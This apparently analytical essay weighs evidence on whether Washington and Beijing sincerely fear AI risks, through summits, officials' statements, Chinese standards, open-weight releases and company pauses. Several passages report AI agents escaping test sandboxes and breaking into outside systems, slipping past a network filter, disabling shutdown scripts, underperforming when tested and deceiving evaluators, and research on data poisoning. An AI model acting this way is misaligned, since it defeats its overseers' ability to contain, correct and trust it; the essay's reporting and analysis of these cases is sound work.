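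The statement is more useful as evidence about linkage, meaning whether a government makes agreement on one subject depend on concessions in another. According to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), Xi opened the meeting by attacking the technology controls that the Biden administration called "small yard, high fences." Biden defended the controls, and Sullivan said the administration would advise Trump's team to keep them. Xi agreed to the nuclear sentence anyway. The closest thing to an exchange that the White House mentioned was that each country had co-sponsored the other's nonbinding UN resolution on AI.

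### The Beijing summit, May 2026

China was the first to announce Trump and Xi's agreement to start an AI dialogue, and its announcement named no topics. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, written the following week, noted that Washington had issued no matching statement. But Bessent listed "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, next to trade and investment. He said the talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, had earlier suggested a wider agenda, saying that drivers should "check brakes before setting off".

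Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but Beijing never confirmed that timetable, and in mid-July analysts were still debating who should attend the opening meeting. Neither government has explained the delay. It could reflect disagreement over the agenda, or the ordinary slowness of two bureaucracies that had not formally discussed AI risk for two years.

Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the leaders had not discussed chip controls. But during the visit Washington licensed H200 chips for several of China's largest technology companies, according to ORF Middle East's *Chips Without Architecture*. A suspicious American could see the licences as a concession made in exchange for the dialogue, though an odd one, because Beijing was discouraging its companies from buying the chips. CSIS reported that none had shipped, and blamed Chinese restrictions on purchases.

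Bessent said the United States could hold these talks because it was ahead in AI. ORF Middle East concluded that Washington was treating cooperation as "an instrument of competitive position rather than a safety obligation". That may be too harsh, since a government that was ahead but worried about AI's risks could say the same thing to reassure voters that it was not being weak. But the remark was bound to sound bad in Beijing. It also conflicts with the Chinese theory that Washington seeks guardrails when its lead is small, unless Bessent was exaggerating the lead.

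Americans asked what China's choice of negotiators for Geneva showed about its intentions, and the same question applies to Bessent. He runs the Treasury and has been leading the trade talks, and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, also handles trade. The Treasury later helped write the rule against renting chips abroad. An analyst in Beijing who applied Center's reasoning about the Chinese delegation could conclude that Washington sees AI safety as one more item in a commercial bargain. A more innocent explanation is that Trump trusts Bessent with China and that banks were among the first institutions to worry about what Mythos could do. The choice of a trade negotiator is therefore weak evidence of motive, as was the choice of diplomats for Geneva.

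### From Washington to Shenzhen

The United States and China described the same arrangement differently after their September summit. According to Berkowitz, the White House promised in its fact sheet a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. In its statement the following day, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The different names show that Beijing would accept a meeting Washington wanted without adopting the term "super intelligence", and that the White House was willing to announce more agreement than there was, but they reveal little about either government's concern for safety.

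McGuire thought the summit's results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA. He was more positive about dialogue than he had been in May, saying that talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Analysts expected the next round at or around the Shenzhen summit in November. They said that exchanging information about recent incidents, safety practices and views of the risks would be enough to show that both sides were serious about keeping the channel open.

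The Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen and that the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Officials could have met privately or elsewhere. The new American rule on remote access to chips would have given Beijing a reason to delay, but no one has reported that Beijing refused a meeting, and Washington may have been unprepared.

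The Shenzhen summit did produce an unwritten understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA, which cites remarks Bessent made on CNBC afterward. Chinese state media reported that Xi called for human control of AI, which is compatible with Bessent's account but much more general. The Lima sentence, by contrast, appeared in both governments' summaries.

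A strict version of the Shenzhen understanding would seriously constrain both militaries. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an enemy does. Having to wait for a person to think would slow those decisions. But a commander who approves whatever the machine recommends has also taken part in the decision, and Liao expects commanders under wartime pressure to do that. Without a written definition, a government could therefore accept the principle without changing how its military makes decisions.

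McGuire had predicted in May that nuclear weapons would be the only military field in which the two countries willingly gave up the advantages of AI. He was wrong if Bessent's account is right and the commitment has real content, but neither is certain yet. A written text specifying which decisions the rule covers, and how much time and information the human must have, would allow a proper test of his prediction.

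### What bargaining can reveal

The record is fairly good evidence that both governments care more about chips than about any safety agreement they have discussed so far. Chinese officials raised chip controls at Geneva, and Xi raised them himself at Lima, in a wide-ranging meeting where the nuclear statement took up one sentence. American officials have consistently refused to trade the controls away. Singer writes that Washington rejected a "chips for safety" deal in 2024, though he does not say who proposed it. A government with those priorities can still fear AI, particularly if it expects a shortage of computing power to hurt this year and a runaway system to appear in five years or never.

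Beijing has so far agreed only to safety measures that required it to give up almost nothing. Neither government appears to have proposed a limit on China's laboratories, so nobody outside the talks knows whether Beijing would insist on chips in return, and the record doesn't show how much advantage either side would give up for safety. Both governments have endorsed principles, but neither has published a definition, threshold or inspection procedure agreed with the other.

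Bargaining alone is weak evidence of whether either side is sincere. A Chinese official who was seriously worried about runaway AI would still ask for chips, and an American official with the same worry would probably still refuse. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai would welcome exchanges on incident reports and testing methods, but she says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. Her position is consistent with concern about AI, with national pride and with a wish to avoid constraints.

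Private questions might be more informative than public demands. If Chinese officials asked how American laboratories check whether a model will resist being shut down, and then used the answer at home, their interest would be hard to explain as an attempt to get chips. But, as Sheehan notes, learning to test a model for a dangerous ability can also help a developer build that ability. Singer suggests starting with how to organise the teams that try to make a model misbehave, while withholding their specific prompts and any sensitive biological knowledge, which would partly avoid this problem. A government that only wanted to catch up would gain little from that conversation, so a government's willingness to spend time and experts on it would be some evidence of concern.

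## What each side tells its own audience

Negotiators choose their words with the rival in mind, which is one reason the talks revealed so little. What officials tell their own colleagues, voters and newspaper readers is usually better evidence of what they believe. When a Chinese minister warns Party officials about AI, he is speaking to people who have no power to relax American chip controls. The warning may even hinder the government's effort to put AI in every factory, because it gives cautious officials an excuse to wait.

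In the earlier example, an analyst who saw a 30% chance that Beijing was sincere raised that estimate only to 31% after a speech that almost any government would make. Suppose a worried government would give its own officials the same warning 60% of the time, and an unworried one 30% of the time. The analyst's estimate would then rise to 46%. These figures are also illustrative. On any plausible numbers, domestic speech is stronger evidence than diplomacy but still leaves much uncertainty by itself.

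A government that isn't worried about AI might still warn about its dangers for domestic reasons. In China, officials advance by repeating the leader's phrases and censors remove much that contradicts the Party line, so neither agreement nor silence reliably shows what anyone thinks. In the United States, companies pay for much of what voters and politicians hear about AI. Foreigners also read these domestic messages. China's minister of state security wrote about AI for a Chinese magazine in September 2026, and three days later China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) described the article in English for foreign readers.

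Several of these pressures encourage officials to emphasize rivalry. An official who wants money or authority does better by blaming a foreign enemy than by describing a hazard that nobody intended. Domestic speech probably exaggerates rivalry in both countries, so a worry that doesn't blame a foreign enemy deserves particular attention.

### The minister's six risks

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published his article on 13 September in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the country's internet regulator manages. The Los Angeles Times read it as a warning about runaway AI, and an unnamed American official told the newspaper that the article accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a summary on the Chinese financial site JRJ, lists the risks Chen named.

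| Risk | Chen's examples | Whom or what he blames |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts that spread rumours | "Hostile forces" |
| Cyberattack | Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Some countries and organisations |
| Spying and leaks | AI tools that gather Chinese data, and open-source agents that outsiders can operate remotely | Foreign spies, careless Chinese users, flawed software |
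| Monopoly | Blacklists, technology controls, closed models | Countries with a lead in AI |
| Strain on government | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, automated decisions for which nobody answers | The technology and outdated laws |
| Warfare | AI in the conflict between Iran, Israel and the United States | The contest for military advantage |

None of Chen's six concerns is an AI system that escapes human control. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) contrasts them with the American debate for that reason. The American official's remark is therefore evidence that Beijing privately fears deepfakes, hackers and foreign spies, but much weaker evidence that it fears an AI nobody can stop. As an example of a deepfake, Kyle Chan of Brookings described to Infobae a fake video in which Xi makes an announcement he never made. The remark also came from an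 administration divided over whether to negotiate at all, and a supporter of talks would have had some reason to portray Beijing as worried.

Chen's fears are probably real, though his job encourages them. His ministry exists to find hostile forces, and he gains authority if AI makes them more dangerous. His complaints about opaque algorithms and badly designed software are more persuasive, since he could not blame foreigners for all of those problems.

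The article is also slight evidence against the American suspicion. If Beijing were feigning concern to get chips, listing the technology controls among the dangers, as Chen did, would be an odd way to do it. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told Infobae that the article drew a red line before the September summit, and that Beijing would never trade data sovereignty or political security for an international safety deal. If he is right, Chen was writing partly to tell Washington that Beijing would refuse such a trade.

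Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, puts the Party's leadership first among his remedies for AI risks, according to *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. He also proposes a monitoring platform for AI security and more research on chips and software. In his article, translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". Americans who fear runaway AI usually want developers to slow down, whereas Chen wants China to build more of its own AI so that it depends less on foreign AI. His article therefore can't show whether Beijing would sacrifice any progress for safety.

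### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi himself called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for AI that stays under human control, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He also objected to stretching the concept of national security, according to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*. That is Beijing's usual complaint about Washington's justification for its chip controls.

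A government with mixed motives would make both points in one speech, but so would one that only wanted the controls lifted. The audience was also international, so the speech is weaker evidence. But a Chinese leader's public words are also instructions to his subordinates. Chen began his article by setting out Xi's statements on AI under eight headings and telling readers to study them. After July, a Chinese official who wanted to work on loss of control could quote Xi in support. Chan told the Los Angeles Times that the subject was appearing more often in official speeches and documents.

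Concern about loss of control had not displaced the older worries. Chen, writing two months after the speech, did not include loss of control among his six risks. In June, *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026), published on a page for theoretical articles in the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, had called AI a key variable in national security. *人工智能学会“使坏”，我们怎么办* (2026), a column for general readers in the same newspaper, appeared six days before Xi spoke and dealt with deepfake fraud, addictive algorithms and plausible falsehoods.

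Chinese officials also use the language of AI safety to criticise Washington. In March 2026 a reporter asked the defence ministry about the American military's use of AI in Venezuela and Iran. The spokesman, Jiang Bin, replied that unrestricted military AI erodes the ethics of war and lets algorithms decide who lives. Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* carried the exchange in Chinese and English, under a heading about avoiding "technological runaway". Jiang may believe this, but any spokesman would have used the question to criticise the United States.

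### Scientists speaking to Chinese audiences

Chinese scientists have been discussing AI risks in Chinese for years. Logogram's newsletter post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three of them, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo. Its author thinks it quite unlikely that they are staging concern for foreigners, because most of the material is in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and much of it comes from speeches that were given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted in English.

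Vanity explains some of the AI safety talk better than deceit does. The author suspects that certain experts talk about AI safety to place themselves among the world's far-sighted thinkers, especially those who came to the subject recently and contribute little. Zhang may also have a financial motive, as chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products.

Huang's safety talk is harder to dismiss as strategic cover. He wrote in 2015 about machines that could surpass the human brain, helped write a 2021 paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models. But the Beijing Academy of AI, which he chairs, has not produced much safety research. Zhou's Shanghai AI Laboratory has, which gives Zhou's statements more support.

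None of the three speaks for the government. According to Logogram, Chinese intellectuals have considerable freedom on subjects where the leadership has not reached a firm view, so what they say about those subjects gives some indication of what they think. By that reasoning, their older statements are the most useful, because a scientist who warned about AGI in 2015 was expressing a personal view, while one who warns about loss of control now may be quoting Xi.

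On 25 July 2026 a forum on AI ethics met in Beijing, days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Although this gave the speakers an easy chance to blame the Americans, *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事* (招, 刘 and 孔, 2026) reports that they discussed weaknesses of AI in general. Zeng Yi, an AI ethics researcher, said his team had catalogued 176 kinds of harmful human behaviour and had seen fewer than 30 in large models so far, so most of the danger had yet to appear. Chen Xiaoping, a roboticist, was more concerned with industrial accidents, unclear liability and inequality. The forum is good evidence of concern among Chinese scientists, though of these two only Zeng described something close to the American fear.

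### Two collections of statements

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compares what prominent people in each country had said about extreme AI risk. For China, Wasil and Durgin first searched for the Chinese term for AGI, then used the results to find further search terms, including those for "existential risk" and "alignment". They favoured Chinese officials and senior academics at institutions that advise the government. For the United States, they concentrated on policymakers and testimony to official bodies.

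Experts in both countries worried about AGI, rapidly self-improving AI and systems escaping human control. Chinese sources, unlike American ones, also dealt with political content. A Chinese standard for generative AI told companies both to be cautious about models that could deceive people or copy themselves and to suspend any user who typed five illegal or "unhealthy" prompts in a day.

Wasil and Durgin searched only for statements that acknowledged extreme risk, and they said they were not measuring how widely people held such views. Their search could show that concern existed in both countries, but not how influential it was. They attributed fear of human extinction to an influential minority of Chinese scholars. Their American examples included senators from both parties who worried about catastrophe, but those statements were a poor guide to the administration that took office the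 following January.

MIRI's list needs more caution because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence and so has a reason to show that China would cooperate. It described the list as statements "demonstrating" China's wish to coordinate. Nearly all of the twelve entries record things said to foreigners, for example at Davos, at the UN Security Council or on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders. The list omits the Chinese delegates' reported dismissal of runaway AI at Geneva.

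The quotations help hold Beijing to its words, since Xi can't easily deny having called for human control. But they can't show how often Chinese officials dismiss the danger, and a Chinese campaigner could compile an equally encouraging list of American statements.

### Whether the worry is the same

People in the two countries may mean different things by "loss of control". *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025), a glossary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), notes that Chinese writing had no established definition of the term for AI. It distinguishes a machine that fails to run according to rules or human wishes from people losing the ability to manage it. The first could cover a chatbot that gives a forbidden answer. Zhang said in 2022 that humans had already lost control of machines while the machines were still rudimentary, by which he meant that neural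 networks behave unpredictably. An American who heard that might picture an AI resisting shutdown.

Beijing's worries about AI were political first, and those worries remain strong. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) found that ChatGPT's success made China fear falling behind and fear for the security of its ideology and regime, and that the government responded with rules to preserve stability at home. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reported that by August 2024 safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still entangled with competition. The change since then is clearest in technical documents. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that a safety framework from two bodies under the internet regulator barely touched on misuse or loss of control in 2024, and that the 2025 edition gave both more prominence. The standards framework of September 2026 extended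 to self-improving AI.

Sheehan found the Chinese more sceptical about the risk of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, a central American worry. He suggested that China does not feel besieged by foreign terrorists as America does. Julian Gewirtz, the former Biden official, disagreed, saying the Party constantly imagines the worst. He thought Chinese experts doubted that AI added much to existing dangers, an assumption that may be changing. In March 2026, after discussing the subject with Brookings in Munich, Tsinghua scholars published a report in Chinese on misuse by terrorists and criminals, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026). Talks with Americans had evidently put the subject on their agenda, though one report can't show whether the talks had persuaded anyone in government.

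On this evidence, Beijing is sincerely worried about AI, mainly as a weapon for its enemies and a threat to Party rule. Some scientists and standards officials also sincerely worry that AI could escape control, and Xi has now endorsed that concern, but there is little sign that the security services share it. American and Chinese fears overlap most on AI-assisted hacking, which Chen ranked second and which alarmed Washington in the spring of 2026.

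### Washington before and after Mythos

American officials changed their language more abruptly than Chinese officials did. Gewirtz told ChinaTalk that in 2025 Vice-President Vance and other senior officials mocked AI safety and promised to stop "that nonsense" and concentrate on winning. Gewirtz served in the previous administration and had reason to be critical of its successor. But Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

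Mockery of this kind is evidence against American sincerity about AI safety. It also fits poorly with the Chinese suspicion that American safety talk is a pretext, because a government that wanted a pretext would tell its own voters that the danger was real.

Gewirtz said the administration took AI safety more seriously after Anthropic began briefing officials on Mythos in the spring of 2026. Because the dangerous model was American, officials could not easily have invented the worry to blame China, although they also feared what others would do with such a model.

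In late April, Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists. Treasury Secretary Bessent responded in a post that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard. Within weeks he was presenting AI talks with China as one of the Beijing summit's main achievements. He could sincerely want both talks and American standards, but a Chinese analyst who suspected Washington of wanting to write the rules would have seen the post as better evidence of its aims than the summit.

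In September Trump rejected calls to slow AI development and, according to the Los Angeles Times, dismissed the growing concern about its dangers as a "hoax". He wrote that the only protection needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Less than two weeks later he agreed with Xi on a regular dialogue and an incident channel. Anyone who gives Beijing's domestic statements more weight than its diplomacy would, by the same standard, conclude that Trump was not very worried.

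Trump's posts were also meant to defend American data centres against local opposition, which he accused China of encouraging. Others in his administration were alarmed by the newest models and by summer were backing a loose federal framework for releasing them. This division makes American officials' statements harder to interpret. Xi's speech made it safe for Chinese officials to talk about losing control of AI, but Trump's posts made it risky for American officials to do so, and some who kept quiet in September may have been more worried than they appeared.

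### Americans who doubt one another

Americans often accuse each other of using AI safety talk to hide other aims. Trump's September posts implied that opposition to AI served China. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded pressure group American Edge Project, had made a similar accusation in the spring, when he said after the Sanders panel that lawmakers who asked for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

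Other Americans suspect that warnings about China are themselves strategic cover. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, called it an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done. Transformer discloses an interest of its own, as its main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks and closely linked to Anthropic.

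Almost everyone in the argument has money or influence at stake, so having an interest isn't enough to discredit a warning. It matters more whether people say the same thing to different audiences, as Anthropic does. Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, said at a Politico event in September that nobody could "do safety from second place", and Amodei had made the same point in a public essay a few days earlier. That consistency is modest evidence that the company believes it.

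What American officials tell their own public also affects the debate over AI safety inside China. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. At one of the meetings there, a Chinese participant told the group that this opening made things very hard for people arguing for safety guardrails in China.

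## What each country does at home

People in China who argue for safety guardrails want their government to make AI companies do things they would otherwise skip. Such requirements set back the country's own companies, which launch later or spend money on testing that could have gone into better models. What a government does at home is therefore better evidence of its sincerity than what it says, as long as one asks who lost out from each measure and whether a government with no fear of AI would have taken it anyway.

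Actions that look like concern about AI safety can come from other motives. A ruling party that wants to control what people read will vet chatbots before they launch, and a company that fears lawsuits will withdraw a product that has already done harm. Both actions may make AI safer, but neither shows that anyone is worried about a system escaping human control.

### What China requires before launch

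China's binding AI rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that such a company may have to pass a security assessment and register with regulators before it launches. Afterwards it must police content, protect users and label AI-generated material. Regulators can also review how a model was built by inspecting its training data and algorithms. But no rule gives independent evaluators an ongoing place inside a laboratory during training, which Amodei has proposed for American companies.

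These rules have held back Chinese products. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that in 2023 Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the internet regulator finished its rules on generative AI, then released several major products once the rules took effect that August. The delay came when ChatGPT was already famous and Beijing was afraid of falling behind. A government interested only in catching up would have allowed the chatbots to be released sooner. The delay is good evidence that Beijing will slow its own companies for something it cares about, in this case largely political content.

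The same episode is evidence against Beijing's sincerity about loss of control. Its regulators can stop a launch, but neither Zhao nor Outlook India mentions them stopping one because a model might deceive its developers or improve itself. The regulators may have done so quietly.

Practice can also be looser than the written rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the national standard on basic safety requirements for generative AI services as *Cybersecurity Technology*. In its introduction to the translation, CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese companies. Regulators also gave ground to industry on AI companions, chatbots that offer emotional company. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final regulation softened several requirements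 but strengthened the protection of children. The regulation bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14. The ban gives Beijing no advantage over Washington, so it is hard to read as a show for foreigners. It is evidence that Chinese officials sincerely worry about some harms from AI, though not the one that most frightens Amodei.

Chinese policy addressed loss of control more directly in May 2026, when the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. Outlook India reports that under their policy, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final decision. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agents, which Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, says would be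 the first in the world.

Beijing might have done much of this even if it weren't worried about AI safety, because it wants AI in every industry and factories won't buy agents that ignore instructions. The mandatory standard could become better evidence of that worry if it makes companies hold back agents that customers would have bought.

### A framework that binds nobody

The most explicit official Chinese document on runaway AI is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published it on 14 September 2026 under the internet regulator's guidance. The committee warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people may not be able to foresee or control where this leads. The risks it lists include models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities, refuse instructions and acquire outside resources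 without permission.

The committee also cites industry reports that some models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, others deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and others broke out of isolation into real outside systems to raise their test scores. The last case sounds like the attack on Hugging Face. If it is, Chinese standards officials were using American disclosures within two months of the attack, and a warning from one country reached the other without any special channel.

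Companies don't have to follow the framework. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still use it as a standard to judge companies. That gives companies some reason to comply, but outsiders can't tell how strong that reason is.

Several features of the document would suit a government using safety talk for advantage. The committee calls innovation "the first priority". Under supply-chain risks, it accuses "certain countries" of using export controls to cut off chips and software, presenting a trade grievance as a safety risk. It treats a model's output of illegal information as a safety failure, and illegal information in China includes political speech the Party forbids. It printed a full English translation in the same volume, ten days before Xi's visit to Washington.

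The text's history, however, is modest evidence of real concern among the people who write Chinese standards. The 2024 edition already raised the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, as Outlook India recounts, and the 2025 edition sharpened the scenario. By then the Trump administration had shown little interest in talking to Beijing about AI safety, so the warning could not have won anything in negotiations. A government that had invented the worry as a bargaining tool could have dropped it that year. The evidence is only modest because keeping an old paragraph in a new edition takes little effort.

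### Laboratories, institutes and paper counts

Concordia AI counted a 60% rise in Chinese papers on frontier AI safety, but this reflects scientists' interest more than the government's. Without a count of all Chinese AI papers, it is also unclear whether safety's share of the total grew. More papers don't guarantee safer models either. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the group's own tests of frontier models, summarised in May 2026, showed that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated.

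The tests at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory are more persuasive evidence of concern about AI safety than the paper count because they use computing power that China is short of. Its researchers found that corrupting as little as 1% to 5% of a model's data was enough to make it dishonest on unrelated subjects. They also studied agents whose behaviour worsens as they add to their own memory and tools, and tested whether models would copy themselves in escape scenarios. Their reports are public and in English, so American laboratories can use the findings too, as a worried government would want. But publication also brings the laboratory prestige, and a state that funds dozens of research programmes does not necessarily fear what each one studies.

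Other researchers close to the state consider the danger less pressing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank has ranked loss of control as only a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Its advice to officials, that the risk was real but could wait, may also be the best short description of the government's position before 2026. That position would explain why Chinese delegates in Geneva sounded bored by a subject that Chinese scientists were writing about.

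The China AI Safety and Development Association is the Chinese AI safety body that foreigners are most likely to encounter. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) credited the association with bringing together leading experts but saw obstacles to its gaining influence. Either a government worried about AI safety or one concerned about its image would set up an association that mainly holds meetings at an international conference.

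The state also tests Chinese models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, invited companies to register their models for safety tests in June and July 2026, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company that expected to do badly could choose not to register. A published bad result for a leading Chinese company would be better evidence of concern about safety than the certificates, which companies can use to sell their models.

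### Open weights as counter-evidence

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that anyone could download. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's best available model on a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The next day Xi urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", in the same Shanghai speech in which he called for measures against loss of control. In August researchers reported that Kimi K3 had got round the sandbox, or sealed environment, in which the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it.

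For an American who doubts Beijing, the release of open-weight models is the most damaging part of China's domestic record. At least seven Chinese developers now release highly capable ones, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a study from the think tank CNAS that treats these models as a security threat. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation that put GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a few months behind the best American models in ability and far behind them in safety. TC260, a Chinese standards committee, concedes that users can strip out an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't repair every copy. China's binding rules may not cover open-weight releases at all because, as Zhao points out, merely publishing weights may not count as providing a service to the public.

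The Chinese reply is partly about safety. Security teams can inspect an open model and adapt it for defence, whereas outsiders can't easily audit a closed one. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Outlook India. This helps defenders, but it doesn't resolve the worry about loss of control, because nobody can recall an open model that turns out to deceive its users.

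The rest of the reply is that closing its models would set China back. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain openness as a response to China's shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese founders estimate leaves the country about two years behind. Outside developers improve an open model without using Chinese chips, and Chinese chipmakers get a common model to design for. Kendra Schaefer said on the Trivium China Podcast that about 70% of the models on Hugging Face that are adapted from another model now start from a Chinese one. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found that companies had their own commercial reasons for open release and that government support, though substantial, might not last.

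How strongly the releases suggest that Beijing isn't sincerely worried depends on how hard a worried government would find it to stop them. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that an analyst starts with a 30% belief that Beijing is sincerely worried. If a worried government would allow the releases 40% of the time and an unworried one 90% of the time, the belief falls to 16%. If openness is so valuable to a country short of chips that even a worried government would allow them 80% of the time, the belief falls only to 28%. The 80% figure seems closer to the truth while Chinese models trail, but the 40% figure will fit better if they catch up.

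There are signs that China is tightening control over AI models. Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in stages. The company is listed in Hong Kong, and Zhao says that companies whose funding depends on showing growth have reason to release products quickly, so the staged release probably involved some sacrifice. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards a tiered system, with basic models free to all, a security review for frontier models, and the most sensitive models kept for use inside China. A review that delayed popular models would be evidence of concern about safety, but keeping the best models at home would be much weaker evidence, because a government seeking advantage would do the same. In October 2026 China introduced export controls on AI, which Concordia AI did not expect to end open-weight releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes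 that observers have predicted a crackdown ever since DeepSeek's release in January 2025, but Chinese companies have continued to release open models.

Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind. Based on its conduct during COVID-19, she expects Beijing would then close itself off and not share what had happened. That would hurt the incident channel even if Beijing's fear were entirely real.

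### What American companies gave up

Most of the visible restraint in the United States has come from companies. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

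In September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had promised to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models after an agent in training slipped past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites. Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

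OpenAI lost time to its rivals by stopping its agents, and Altman later said that slowing down had hurt the company. For a while, OpenAI put safety ahead of commercial advantage. But its lawyers would probably have advised this even if they thought superintelligence was science fiction, because the agents had already broken into another company. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, Australia's prime minister announced in September that one had also hacked an Australian government agency in June.

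The shelved release is somewhat better evidence than the pauses, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before customers had the model. But businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so the company may simply have held back a faulty product. Restraint over a model that works and sells well would be more convincing. So would letting a competitor test one's models, which OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to do earlier in the year.

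In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its most important safety promise, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published rules for handling dangerous models. Semafor reported that the company had dropped it and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the change broke promises many people had relied on, and that nothing in the new policy was a real commitment because Anthropic could rewrite it at any time. He still expected the company to mostly do what it believed was right.

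The change gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic would give up for safety. It would pause if it could do so without losing its place, and otherwise it would probably continue. Amodei's September essay applied the same reasoning to the United States and China. A company might reason this way because it thought its rivals were reckless or because it had tired of an inconvenient promise. The motive hardly matters to a Chinese official, because if American companies will pause only when they have a comfortable lead, every Chinese success makes a pause less likely.

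### Washington and the states

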